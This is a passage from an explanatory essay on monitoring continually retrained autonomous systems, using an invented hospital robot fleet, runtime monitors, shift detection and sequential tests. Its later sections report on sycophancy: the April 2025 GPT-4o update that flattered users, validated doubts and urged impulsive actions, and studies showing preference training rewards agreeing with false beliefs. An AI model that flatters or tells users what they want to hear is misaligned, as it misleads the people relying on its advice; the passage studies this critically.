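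A larger sample allows a fairer rule. With 400 requests, the developer could accept a policy that abandons at most 12 of them. This rule would accept a policy of release quality about nine times in ten, and would accept a policy that delivers exactly 95% of requests less than one time in twenty. But at 40 requests a day, the trial would take ten days.

Results from a small stage may also change at full scale. A few robots can save time by using a quiet corridor, but the corridor becomes busy if the whole fleet uses it. Keeping urgent medicines on the old policy during the first stage protects patients, but the trial then produces no evidence about E1.

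With nightly retraining, the developer has time only for replay and a short staged release, which can catch serious faults but can't establish that a version meets R4. Retraining once a month would allow time for a day of shadow running, a ten-day trial and more than two weeks of full service, but the robots would adapt more slowly to a new ward or a closed corridor. The hospital would have to decide whether faster adaptation is worth the loss of evidence.

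## Checking that the assumptions behind earlier evidence still hold

Checks that a policy passed at night can stop being valid evidence by mid-morning, even if the policy hasn't changed, because an assumption behind them has become false. Suppose the invented hospital has two lifts and closes one for repairs at nine o'clock. The robots now share the other with beds and linen trolleys and sometimes find no lift free, so A1 ("a lift is always available") is false. No requirement has failed, and almost every delivery so far has arrived on time, but the tests behind R1 relied on A1, so they are no longer evidence about how the robots will perform this afternoon.

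Proofs and tests both support statements of the form "if A, then R", where A describes the surroundings and R is the requirement. When A is false, the statement is still true, but R may not hold. The lift closure affects only the evidence that depends on lifts, not the proof for the speed limiter, so someone has to record which evidence depends on which assumption. Without that record, staff who hear about the closure can only ignore it or distrust all the evidence.

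A program can check A1 by reading the lifts' status. Other assumptions consist of equations, rules or probabilities and take more work to check. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) calls such checking "runtime validation". It uses "validation" in the modelling sense, which is different from asking stakeholders whether the system serves them.

### Three monitors from one proof

Mitsch and Platzer explain their method with a water tank. A controller measures the water level *x* and sets the flow *f*, which is positive when the tank fills and negative when it drains. The level must never exceed a maximum *m*. The controller runs again after at most ε seconds, and the model allows it to choose any flow that satisfies:

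−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε

Even if the largest permitted flow continues for the full ε seconds, the level rises by only *m* − *x*, to the maximum. Mitsch and Platzer used a theorem prover to show that the modelled tank never overflows.

A real tank may have a leaking valve or a slow clock, and its control software may not follow the model. An alarm when the level passes *m* would come too late, because the tank would already have overflowed. ModelPlex instead derives three monitors from the verified model:

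1. The *controller monitor* checks the chosen flow against the formula above before the valve moves. If the flow is outside the range, an action already proved safe, such as draining the tank, replaces it.
2. The *model monitor* runs at the next measurement. It checks that the new level equals the old level plus flow multiplied by time, and that no more than ε seconds have passed. If not, the tank is not behaving like the model, and the safe action follows.
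3. The *prediction monitor* also runs before the valve moves. It checks that the level would stay safe until the next measurement even if the real flow differed from the model by a stated maximum.

The theorem prover derives the model monitor by trying to prove that the model could have moved from the previous measured state to the current one. It cannot finish the proof in advance because the result depends on the measurements, so the remaining formulas become the monitor. Because the difficult reasoning is done before release, the running system only has to do arithmetic.

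If the tank starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive measurements passes the model monitor, then every measured state is safe. To conclude anything about the time between measurements, engineers also need a limit on how far the real tank can deviate from the model. Mitsch and Platzer state that no method can guarantee safety without such a limit. Without one, the monitors can only give the earliest possible warning.

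In the simulation, the maximum level was 1 and the controller ran every two seconds. At four seconds, it chose too large a flow, and the controller monitor replaced this with draining. Between 12 and 14 seconds, a disturbance added 0.05 to the level each second. The controller had chosen a permitted flow, so the controller monitor detected no violation. The model monitor detected the deviation from the model at 14 seconds, in time for the safe action to prevent an overflow.

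This depended on the controller having chosen a modest flow. The disturbance added 0.1 in two seconds, so the largest permitted flow would have taken the level to 1.1 before the model monitor ran again. The prediction monitor is meant to handle this case. At a level of 0.6, the original formula allows a flow of up to 0.2. Allowing for a disturbance of 0.05 reduces the limit to 0.15.

Mitsch and Platzer add tolerances to the model and then prove safety again, because sensors and clocks are imprecise and a monitor that required exact equality would fail at almost every reading. Wider tolerances cause fewer false alarms, but the controller has to be more cautious for the proof to succeed.

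Automatically deriving controller monitors took 0.3 to 23.4 seconds for models of the tank, a cruise control, a speed-limit system and a ground robot. The simulation covered only the tank. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) later evaluated verified controllers and monitors on commodity robot hardware.

In the invented hospital, suppose the evidence for R2 depends on robots braking at 1 m/s². A robot travelling at 0.9 m/s should slow to 0.5 m/s in 0.4 seconds. If it is still moving at 0.7 m/s after that time on a freshly washed floor, a model monitor would report the difference even with nobody nearby. Before a robot came too close to anyone, the hospital would learn that its evidence for R2 was out of date.

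### One model of the surroundings, used twice

Some components make yes-or-no decisions and have no equation of motion. Developers can verify these by model checking, in which software explores every sequence of situations that a model permits. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) use one description of the surroundings for both model checking before release and a monitor afterwards.

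Their first case is a cruise control that receives four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car has reached the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. With no assumptions, any of the 16 combinations can occur at every step. Ferrando and colleagues assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. These two assumptions reduced the search from 7,378 states to 2,947, and the time from about 12 minutes to four and a half.

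The first constraint excludes the situation in which a driver is most likely to crash. To show the consequences, Ferrando and colleagues changed the program so that it never overrode the driver. Model checking then succeeded only with the constraints, because without them a driver who keeps accelerating can prevent the car from ever braking. In a simulator, accelerating when it was unsafe could still crash the car. The monitor did not prevent the crash, but it reported the violation at the moment of acceleration and identified the violated assumption on which the proof depended.

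The second case is a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity patrolling four points. The model checker ran out of memory without constraints, but with nine constraints it finished in 51 seconds after examining 10,438 states. One constraint required that a command to open the rover's mast be followed by a report that the mast was open. Ferrando and colleagues then made the mast fail. The monitor raised an alarm when the rover issued its next command, to turn the wheels, before the report had arrived. If the rover had issued no further command, the monitor would have had no event to reject and would have raised no alarm. As with R3, adding a deadline would fix this.

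The monitor took about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the car and 0.68 for the rover, with little effect on memory. The time per event didn't grow with the length of the trace. The measurements come from an ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory, so they don't show how the monitor would perform on a spacecraft. Both violations were deliberate, so they show that the monitor can detect a broken assumption, but not how often drivers or masts would break one.

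In an earlier version of the work, *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018), developers who find a violated assumption during testing revise it, repeat the model checking and test again. If the violation occurs after release, the system should hand over to a person or a fail-safe system, or reason again about whether it is still safe.

### Changed inputs and changed error rates

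Nobody can write rules for every way a hospital corridor may look. Software that learned to recognise people in camera images therefore depends on a different assumption, that the images it receives in use resemble those its developers tested it on.

Developers can test this assumption by monitoring the inputs, or they can monitor how often the software is wrong. The results can differ, as three invented cases show:

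| What happens in the hospital | Inputs | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Staff receive uniforms in a new colour, and the software recognises people as well as before | Changed | Unchanged |
| Dirt on a lens blurs the images, and the software misses people | Changed | More frequent |
| A lift closes, but the route policy receives the same map and the same kinds of request, and its predicted arrival times are too early | Unchanged | More frequent |

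Monitoring inputs gives an early warning and doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. A common method, described in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026), reduces each input to a score, such as the software's confidence, and raises an alarm when the scores no longer resemble earlier ones. If the monitor adds every new score to the comparison sample, scores recorded after a change gradually make the change look normal. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids this by keeping the comparison sample fixed.

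To monitor errors, developers need correct answers, which may require staff to look through hours of video. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce this work by combining a few human labels with many automatic ones. Suppose a second program labels 1,000 images and, using its labels, developers estimate that the software's error rate is 6%. On another 100 images, which staff have also checked, the program finds seven errors and the staff find ten. The program's estimate is three percentage points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 9%. The paper also discusses methods that use no human labels, but these rely on hard-to-check assumptions about the software's calibration (how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy).

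Under one definition, a shift is harmful if the average error rate since deployment exceeds the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. This average can be slow to reflect a late change. If the error rate is 2% for 100 days and then rises to 10%, the average takes another 34 days to exceed 4%. Restarting the average after each retraining would remove this delay for the invented fleet's route policy, but each version would then have only one day of data.

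*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) measures how much it can matter whether a monitor tracks inputs or errors. In simulations where the scores shifted but the errors did not, its error-based monitor raised an alarm in 0.3% of runs, compared with 96.9% for a test of the scores. In a trial with language models answering exam questions, the error-based monitor raised alarms in all 210 runs with a harmful shift and in none of the other 240.

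The same work warns that some methods continually adjust their own threshold to keep performance steady, so a harmful shift does not show in their output. It also warns that old calibration data can be misleading after an update. When a smaller language model replaced a larger one, calibrating on the old model's scores led to a miss rate of 15.4%, against a target of 10%, while fresh calibration kept it to 8.9%. A developer who replaces a policy every night should therefore check yesterday's thresholds before reusing them.

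### Testing as often as one likes

A conventional statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate is designed for one use. If the hospital applies it to fresh data every day and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that repeating such a test indefinitely will eventually produce a false alarm.

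If the number of tests is fixed, developers can divide the 5% among them, giving each of 30 daily tests 0.17%. An *anytime-valid* test doesn't require them to choose the number of tests in advance. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs and however often people look at the result.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) explains such tests as betting against a model. A gambler starts with one euro and stakes all her money on each observation. The payoffs must be fair, meaning that she can't expect to gain if the model is right. If she becomes rich anyway, the model is probably wrong.

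A1 needs a less absolute form for this, since a single busy lift refutes "always". Suppose the developer repeats the simulations with a new assumption: whatever has happened before, a robot's next call for a lift has at most a 10% chance of leading to a wait of more than two minutes. The gambler's money triples after a long wait and shrinks to 7/9 after a short one. At exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. Four calls might go as follows:

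| Call | Wait | Factor | Money after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long | 3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | Short | 7/9 | 2.33 |
| 3 | Long | 3 | 7.00 |
| 4 | Long | 3 | 21.00 |

For a 5% limit on false alarms, the alarm threshold is 1/0.05, or 20, so the test raises an alarm after the fourth call. By Ville's inequality, if the assumption is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. How quickly the test detects a real change depends on the bet. If 40% of waits became long, this bet would typically take about ten calls to raise an alarm. If only 15% did, the gambler would tend to lose money and the test would probably never raise one. With a gentler bet, using factors of 1.5 and 17/18, the test would detect the 15% rate after roughly 245 calls. The gambler can also put half her money on each bet, which is still fair. The alarm then sounds when her total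 reaches 20.

Kurečka and colleagues average over many bets in a similar way. In 925 tests across 23 simulated environments, their monitors generally detected errors in the model sooner than existing monitors did. Farran's monitor, which checks whether predicted probabilities match what happens, had detection rates close to those of the best alternatives, but took much longer to detect changes that affected only some of the inputs.

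Retraining doesn't alter the lifts, so the hospital can continue the lift test from one policy to the next. A test of a policy's own error rate has to start again each morning, and running 30 separate tests at 5% brings back the original problem of accumulating false alarms. The developer would have to give each policy's test a smaller share of the permitted false alarms.

### When a broken assumption matters

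An alarm about an assumption means that some evidence has lapsed, but the system may not be failing, and stopping the whole fleet whenever a lift closes would also harm patients. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) similarly argues that harmless shifts should not trigger costly intervention in systems whose true results arrive late. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) proposes testing whether the current decision has become inadequate, which is often more useful than testing whether the data have changed.

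The decision for the invented fleet is whether to keep using the current policy with one lift. R1 allows 20 late deliveries a day, and the policy already produces 16, so there is room for four more. The developer can repeat the simulation with one lift. If it predicts three more late deliveries a day, the fleet should still meet R1, and the new simulation replaces the lapsed evidence. If it predicts nine more, the fleet will probably violate R1, and the hospital can act before that happens.

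The same closure can be harmless for one item on the list but not for another. If all three extra late deliveries were urgent medicines for the far ward, they would make an already bad situation under E1 worse. The new result also depends on its own assumptions, such as the remaining lift continuing to work and the repairs finishing before the weekend's visitors arrive.

### Assumptions nobody wrote down

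Someone had to list A1 before anyone could write a monitor for it. Developers can find some unlisted assumptions before release by removing constraints from the model of the surroundings. When Ferrando and colleagues did this with their modified cruise control, the proof failed, which showed that the program depended on the driver acting sensibly. For the hospital, developers could check a model in which lifts, doors and people can do anything. This would produce a list of situations in which deliveries fail, and staff could say which of these really occur. The method can find only assumptions about things that the model includes, and the rover example shows that a model without constraints may be too large to check.

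During operation, developers can compare predictions with results without specifying in advance what might cause a mismatch. The water tank's model monitor detected the extra inflow although it contained no rule about leaks or faulty valves. The hospital could compare each delivery's predicted and actual times. If deliveries become slower while every listed assumption still holds, an unlisted one has probably failed. The pharmacy may have changed its hours, or the adaptation itself may have broken an assumption because the new policy sends so many robots to one lift that they delay each other.

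Such comparisons can miss a large error if they combine cases whose errors cancel out. In an example from Kurečka and colleagues, a simulated agent moves left or right along a line, and the model predicts that 75% of moves succeed, plus or minus ten percentage points. An unmodelled wind raises success to 95% when the agent moves right and lowers it to 55% when it moves left. If the agent moves equally often in both directions, the overall rate is still 75%. A monitor that counts only successes would never detect the wind, but one that also records direction could. In their experiments, monitors missed considerably fewer errors when given suitable information of this kind.

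The hospital therefore has to compare predicted and actual times separately by ward, hour, lift and type of load. It can't check every way of dividing the data, and some changes, such as nurses losing trust in the robots, may not affect the delivery times.

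## Finding out whether people's expectations are being met

Delivery times alone aren't enough to tell whether E1 and E2 are met, so the invented hospital also has to listen to people, watch what they do, and ask someone to judge a sample of the robots' work. This is slower than reading a monitor, and each source misses some people or failures.

### Sources of evidence and their gaps

| Source | What it can reveal in the invented hospital | What it misses |
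|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Failures that annoy someone enough to report them | People who have given up, don't know where to complain or can't recognise the failure |
| Overrides and workarounds | A nurse cancels a request and walks to the pharmacy | Her reasons, and anything she does outside the logs |
| Ratings | Quick reactions from many people | Failures that please people at the time, and harm that appears later |
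| Interviews and field studies | Reasons, and habits that nobody thinks of reporting | Most wards and most days |
| Expert review of sampled cases | Failures that the recipient could not detect | Rare failures, and anything the reviewers were not looking for |
| Reports from people who never chose the system | Patients and visitors whom robots startle or block | People with no means of reporting |

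Complaining takes effort and often requires knowledge. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports one practitioner's view that people ignore automatic surveys or answer them only when unhappy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how some users noticed that ChatGPT was telling them what they wanted to hear. They drew on what they already knew, checked other chatbots, search engines and books, compared releases, or pretended to be a second person. Users who did none of this would not have known there was anything to complain about. Similarly, a nurse knows when a medicine is late, but a patient may not know that it is the wrong one.

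Workarounds are more informative than complaints because people reveal them without filling in a form. But they are ambiguous. A nurse may cancel a request because the robot is slow or because the patient has gone home, so someone has to ask her why.

A field study can settle such questions, but slowly. A participant in a workshop run by Rao and colleagues said an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from human-subjects rules. By then, the invented fleet would be running a policy dozens of versions newer than the one that prompted the study.

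People who never chose to use a system are the easiest to leave out when checking whether expectations are being met, and a survey of users alone would miss them. In *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)*, Glomsrud and Bach (2023) list the stakeholders of an autonomous ferry planned for city canals. Those in direct contact with it include passengers, remote operators, swimmers, kayakers and the crews of other boats. Glomsrud and Bach expect this group to grow to include the city's inhabitants as the ferry changes how people travel. They work through the case from the passengers' point of view because passengers bear the highest risk.

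### Combining the evidence

The hospital could combine these sources as follows:

1. Follow the robots for a day and a night, and note everyone who meets them, waits for them or has to work around them. Give each group a way to report that needs no account or training, such as a telephone number on the robot.
2. For each expectation, choose at least two sources with different gaps. For E1, these could be cancelled requests and interviews with nurses. For E2, they could be observation in the corridors and short conversations with patients.
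3. Label every piece of evidence with the date, the place and the version of the route policy.
4. Report the results separately for each group.
5. Where sources disagree, find out why before combining them. If ratings are high but nurses visit the pharmacy more often, the ratings may come only from wards with good service.
6. Ask people from every affected group to judge a few disputed cases, and record who disagreed and why.

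The fourth step prevents an error like the one in R1. Suppose 27 of 30 nurses find the robots' night service acceptable, but only 2 of 10 patients whose beds are near the corridor do. Overall, 29 of 40 people, or 72.5%, find it acceptable. That figure hides the conflict between the two groups, and interviewing more nurses would raise the percentage without improving the service for patients.

To settle such a conflict, the hospital can look for a safe and legal option that both groups accept, such as sending linen by a quieter route and urgent medicines by the direct one. If there is none, a named person has to decide, give reasons and set a date to review the decision. In the earlier example of a rule for quiet nights, this decision was left to the head of nursing, who isn't neutral between nurses and patients. Someone who speaks for the patients should therefore be able to challenge the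 decision.

Autili and colleagues say the long-term ethical consequences of an action are also uncertain. A patient can say whether last night's noise was tolerable, but probably not whether months of poor sleep will slow recovery on the ward. Finding that out requires a study of outcomes, which more interviews can't replace.

### 300 reviews and 15 policies

Suppose the invented hospital wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of deliveries are unacceptable. Reviewers choose deliveries at random and judge each one from the log and a call to the ward. If a share *p* of deliveries is unacceptable, the chance that *n* reviews find none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1%, this chance falls below 5% at 299 reviews, so the hospital needs about 300 reviews with no unacceptable deliveries.

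Collecting 300 reviews at 20 a day takes 15 days. The developer retrains the policy about 15 times in that period, so the sample mixes different versions, with only 20 reviews of each. If there are no unacceptable cases in those 20 reviews, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, or 56 deliveries a day.

Three hundred reviews are enough only if the reviewers can recognise every unacceptable delivery and find none. A plan that allows for one unacceptable delivery needs 473 reviews in all. Even if a policy's true rate of unacceptable deliveries were 0.2%, 300 reviews would include at least one about 45% of the time. If reviewers recognise only 70% of unacceptable deliveries, they need 427 reviews without finding one.

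A claim about yesterday alone needs fewer reviews, because yesterday had only 400 deliveries. If reviewers check 211 of them and find nothing unacceptable, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that fewer than four of the 400 were unacceptable. But 211 reviews is still more than ten times what the reviewers can manage in a day, and the policy has changed by the time they finish.

**Slower adaptation** is the simplest remedy. If the developer keeps each policy for 30 days, reviews from the first 15 days give the hospital evidence about the current policy for the other 15. Keeping each policy for only 15 days would achieve little, because the last review would take place just before the policy was replaced. However, slower adaptation also keeps a bad policy in use longer unless another check detects the problem.

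**Limits on each change** offer weak protection because small changes add up. Suppose each nightly retraining may alter the routes of at most 2% of deliveries, and that deliveries on unchanged routes remain as acceptable as before. The rate of unacceptable deliveries can then rise by up to two percentage points a night. In the worst case, the newest of 15 policies is 14 points worse than the average policy in the sample. To keep this difference below one point, the developer could change only about one delivery every two days, which would leave almost no room for adaptation. A better limit is measured from a fixed policy that has already passed 300 reviews. If no later policy may differ from it on more than 2% of deliveries, the rate stays below about 3% however often the developer retrains.

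Reviewers can learn more from their 20 daily reviews by sampling where behaviour changed most. Suppose a policy has passed 300 reviews and its successor changes the routes of 60 of the 400 daily deliveries (15%). If the reviewers spend all 20 reviews on changed routes and find nothing unacceptable, they can rule out unacceptable rates above about 14% in that group, which is 2.1% of all deliveries. Based on the earlier reviews, unacceptable unchanged routes add at most another 1%, so the total is below about 3%, compared with 14% if the reviewers had ignored the earlier evidence. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the total is at least 90%.

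This calculation assumes that unchanged routes still produce the same results. They may not if the other robots now crowd the same lift, so the hospital should also review a few deliveries on those routes. It must then weight the results by each group's share of all deliveries. If reviewers find two unacceptable cases among 15 deliveries on changed routes and none among five on unchanged routes, the raw rate is 10%. Because only 15% of all deliveries take changed routes, the estimate for all deliveries is 15% of 2/15, or 2%.

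**Pooling across versions** treats the 15 sets of 20 reviews as one sample of 300. If each set is random, the pooled sample supports a claim about the average of the 15 policies, even if they differ. To apply the result to the current policy, the hospital has to assume it is no worse than the average.

That assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose 14 policies produce no unacceptable deliveries, but 10% of deliveries under the fifteenth, today's policy, are unacceptable. The average is 0.67%, so the claim of "under 1%" is true, but 40 people a day now get an unacceptable delivery. There is about a 12% chance that none of the 20 reviews of today's policy would find one.

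The hospital could instead treat the 15 policies as a sample of what the retraining process produces. It could then make a claim about tomorrow's policy too, but the sample is small. Even if reviewers knew that all 15 were acceptable, they couldn't rule out that the process produces an unacceptable policy as often as 18% of the time.

The invented hospital could reasonably retrain monthly, limit how far each new policy may depart from the last fully reviewed one, and focus reviews on what changed. Pooled results would still help in judging the developer's work over a season.

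### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Larger samples don't help if they measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, even though users had liked it in tests. The company described the episode in two posts.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model's sycophancy went beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI was concerned about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

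OpenAI updates such a model in two steps. It first trains the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's responses with several reward signals and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect the result.

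The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that memory of earlier conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

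Before release, the company had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. None of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users received the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not been asked specifically about sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

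OpenAI had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' impressions. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data it had just added to training. A model trained to earn approval was therefore likely to do well in a test of approval, whether or not its advice was good. The expert testers' judgement was less precise but more independent of the training.

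The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours and was complete about five days after the release began.

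In its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to let users choose among several personalities, since one default could not suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Choice helps with differences in taste, but it could make sycophancy worse because some users would choose the flattering personality.

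In the later post, OpenAI said that problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates. It had not proactively announced this update because it expected the effect to be small. Users therefore had less reason to connect a change in the advice they received with a change in the model.

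Both posts are a company's account of its own mistake, and neither gives figures for the A/B tests or for the increase in sycophancy. The sequence of events is fairly clear, but outsiders can't check how much each training change contributed.

### Training on an indicator

Thumbs-up ratings usually match how well an answer serves the user, but training also affects the cases where they don't.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when a user states a false belief and the model can either agree or correct it. They study a standard form of training, which favours high-reward answers but penalises departures from the original model. In a simple case where all agreeing answers earn the same reward and all corrections earn the same lower or higher reward, their result reduces to:

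new share of agreeing answers = *p*e^(β*g*) / (*p*e^(β*g*) + 1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of agreeing answers before training, *g* is the extra reward for agreeing, and β is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose the model initially agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing earns a reward of 1 while correcting the user earns 0. Training raises the share of agreeing answers to 40% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 2. The average reward rises from 0.20 to 0.65, so anyone who looks only at the reward sees improvement, while the share of users who receive a correction falls from 80% to 35%.

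If corrections earned the higher reward instead, the same training with β = 1 would reduce agreement to about 8%. The outcome therefore depends on which response the indicator rewards when users are wrong. Training changes little if the original model almost always agrees or almost always corrects, because there are few alternative responses to favour.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models, which predict human preferences, score agreeing with a user's mistaken belief above correcting it. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on these questions, increasingly so as the number of answers grew,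 and less common on the others.

So the reward was right more often than not, and an average over all the questions could have made it look good. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer answers that feel supportive, or may share the mistaken belief themselves. They propose lowering the reward when an answer endorses a false belief. The software needed to detect agreement would be another imperfect indicator, and they warn that training may exploit its errors.

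Sycophancy also has sources other than feedback. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After training on example responses, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after later training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

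These results weaken the common claim that human preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. They don't contradict OpenAI's account, because OpenAI was explaining why one update was worse than the version before it, and the three open models had not gone through that update. Developers who want to prevent sycophancy should still examine the example responses as well as the ratings.

The invented fleet could fail in the same way. On the day when four of the far ward's 10 urgent medicines were late, the E1 indicator was 60%. Suppose each was two minutes late, and the developer then adds the indicator to the retraining targets. The next policy delivers nine medicines on time and the tenth after 50 minutes. The indicator rises to 90% and meets the hospital's threshold, but the patient who waited 50 minutes might well have preferred the old policy. The indicator counts a medicine that is 40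 minutes late the same as one that is two minutes late, so retraining doesn't reward a robot for hurrying once it has missed the limit.

The hospital should add a penalty for long delays. It should also keep some evidence, such as interviews and expert reviews, out of training. Even this evidence loses its independence if the developer repeatedly produces several policies and keeps whichever the reviewers like best, because that also selects for policies that please reviewers.

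### Sycophancy since 2025

Sycophancy has not fallen steadily in newer models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 flattered users less and challenged them more than ChatGPT-4o did, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Gemini models' average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave more considerations supporting users' views than opposing them, with no significant trend since 2024.

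*FIGS* (2026) tests models, including recent ones, in conversations of several turns. With the test's basic prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 53.8% of the sycophancy cases and GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4%. A prompt that emphasised facts reduced these rates to 7.2% and 3.1%. But the test also contains cases of "calibrated validation", where some support for the user is appropriate. On these, the factual prompt raised the failure rate from 0.9% for both models to 25.5% for Sol and 15.5% for Astra. A developer who monitored only sycophancy would have seen a large improvement and missed the loss of warranted support.

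The percentages from these works aren't comparable, because each defines and scores sycophancy differently. Results can also depend on the interface and the date of the test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found differences between the chat interface that the public uses and the programming interface that many researchers use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested ChatGPT-5 through its programming interface in August and again in October. In August, negative behaviours were about ten times as common as positive ones, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. A product's test result may therefore not describe what its users receive a few months later.

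A sycophantic chatbot can harm people who never used it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including in cases of deception or illegality. In experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. This also harms the other person in the conflict, who has no way to rate the chatbot's response.

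### What practitioners say is missing

The report by Rao and colleagues, published as NIST AI 800-4 in March 2026, shows that such problems with measurement are common. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025, with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a wider consortium. The staff also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the monitoring of deployed AI systems into six categories, which the last column of this table applies to the invented hospital:

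| Category | NIST's question | Example for the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Count on-time deliveries for R1 |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Check that every ward can reach the dispatch server |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Find out whether nurses rely on it, for E1 |
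| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Look for false requests for morphine |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Check that the logs respect patients' privacy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Study how the fleet changes care and jobs |

Participants described a lack of trusted guidelines for methods and tools. They often didn't know what to measure, which monitoring products had been assessed, or what to do after finding an anomaly. They also lacked reliable correct answers to compare a system's output with, because these tend to be late, expensive or unavailable.

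Human factors had six listed challenges, more than any other category. They include too little research on how people and AI systems influence each other, limited understanding of what users intend, and the work of collecting feedback. The category also made up a larger share of comments in the workshops than in the literature. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected it, which is plausible, but the counts depend on who attended the workshops and which papers the staff selected.

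Participants asked how often to monitor, whether events or the calendar should trigger a new evaluation, and how statistics should change when a system moves from development into use, but the report does not propose a schedule. Both triggers make sense for the invented fleet. Each retraining should trigger a review of the changed routes, and interviews should take place at regular intervals because people's expectations can change while the policy stays the same.

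### Has the system changed, or have the expectations?

If nurses are less satisfied in June than in January, the service may be worse or they may expect more of it. The hospital can tell which by keeping old cases and asking nurses to judge them again.

Suppose reviewers judged 40 deliveries in January and found 38 acceptable. In June, the hospital mixes the records of those 40 with records of 40 recent deliveries, hides the dates, and asks reviewers whether each delivery would be acceptable if it happened today.

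| Deliveries | Judged in | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| January | January | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| January | June | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| June | June | 28 of 40 (70%) |

Acceptance fell by 25 percentage points. The January deliveries can't have changed, so the 10-point difference between the first two rows reflects a change in people's standards. The remaining 15 points reflect a difference between the deliveries, which could result from new policies or changed surroundings, such as a closed lift. The monitors for assumptions can help separate those two causes.

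The same people should judge both times if possible, because a stricter group of nurses would look like a change in expectations. With only forty cases, a difference of four verdicts is weak evidence. The records must also contain whatever matters to the reviewers. If nurses now care about noise but the January logs didn't record it, they can't judge the old cases by the new standard.

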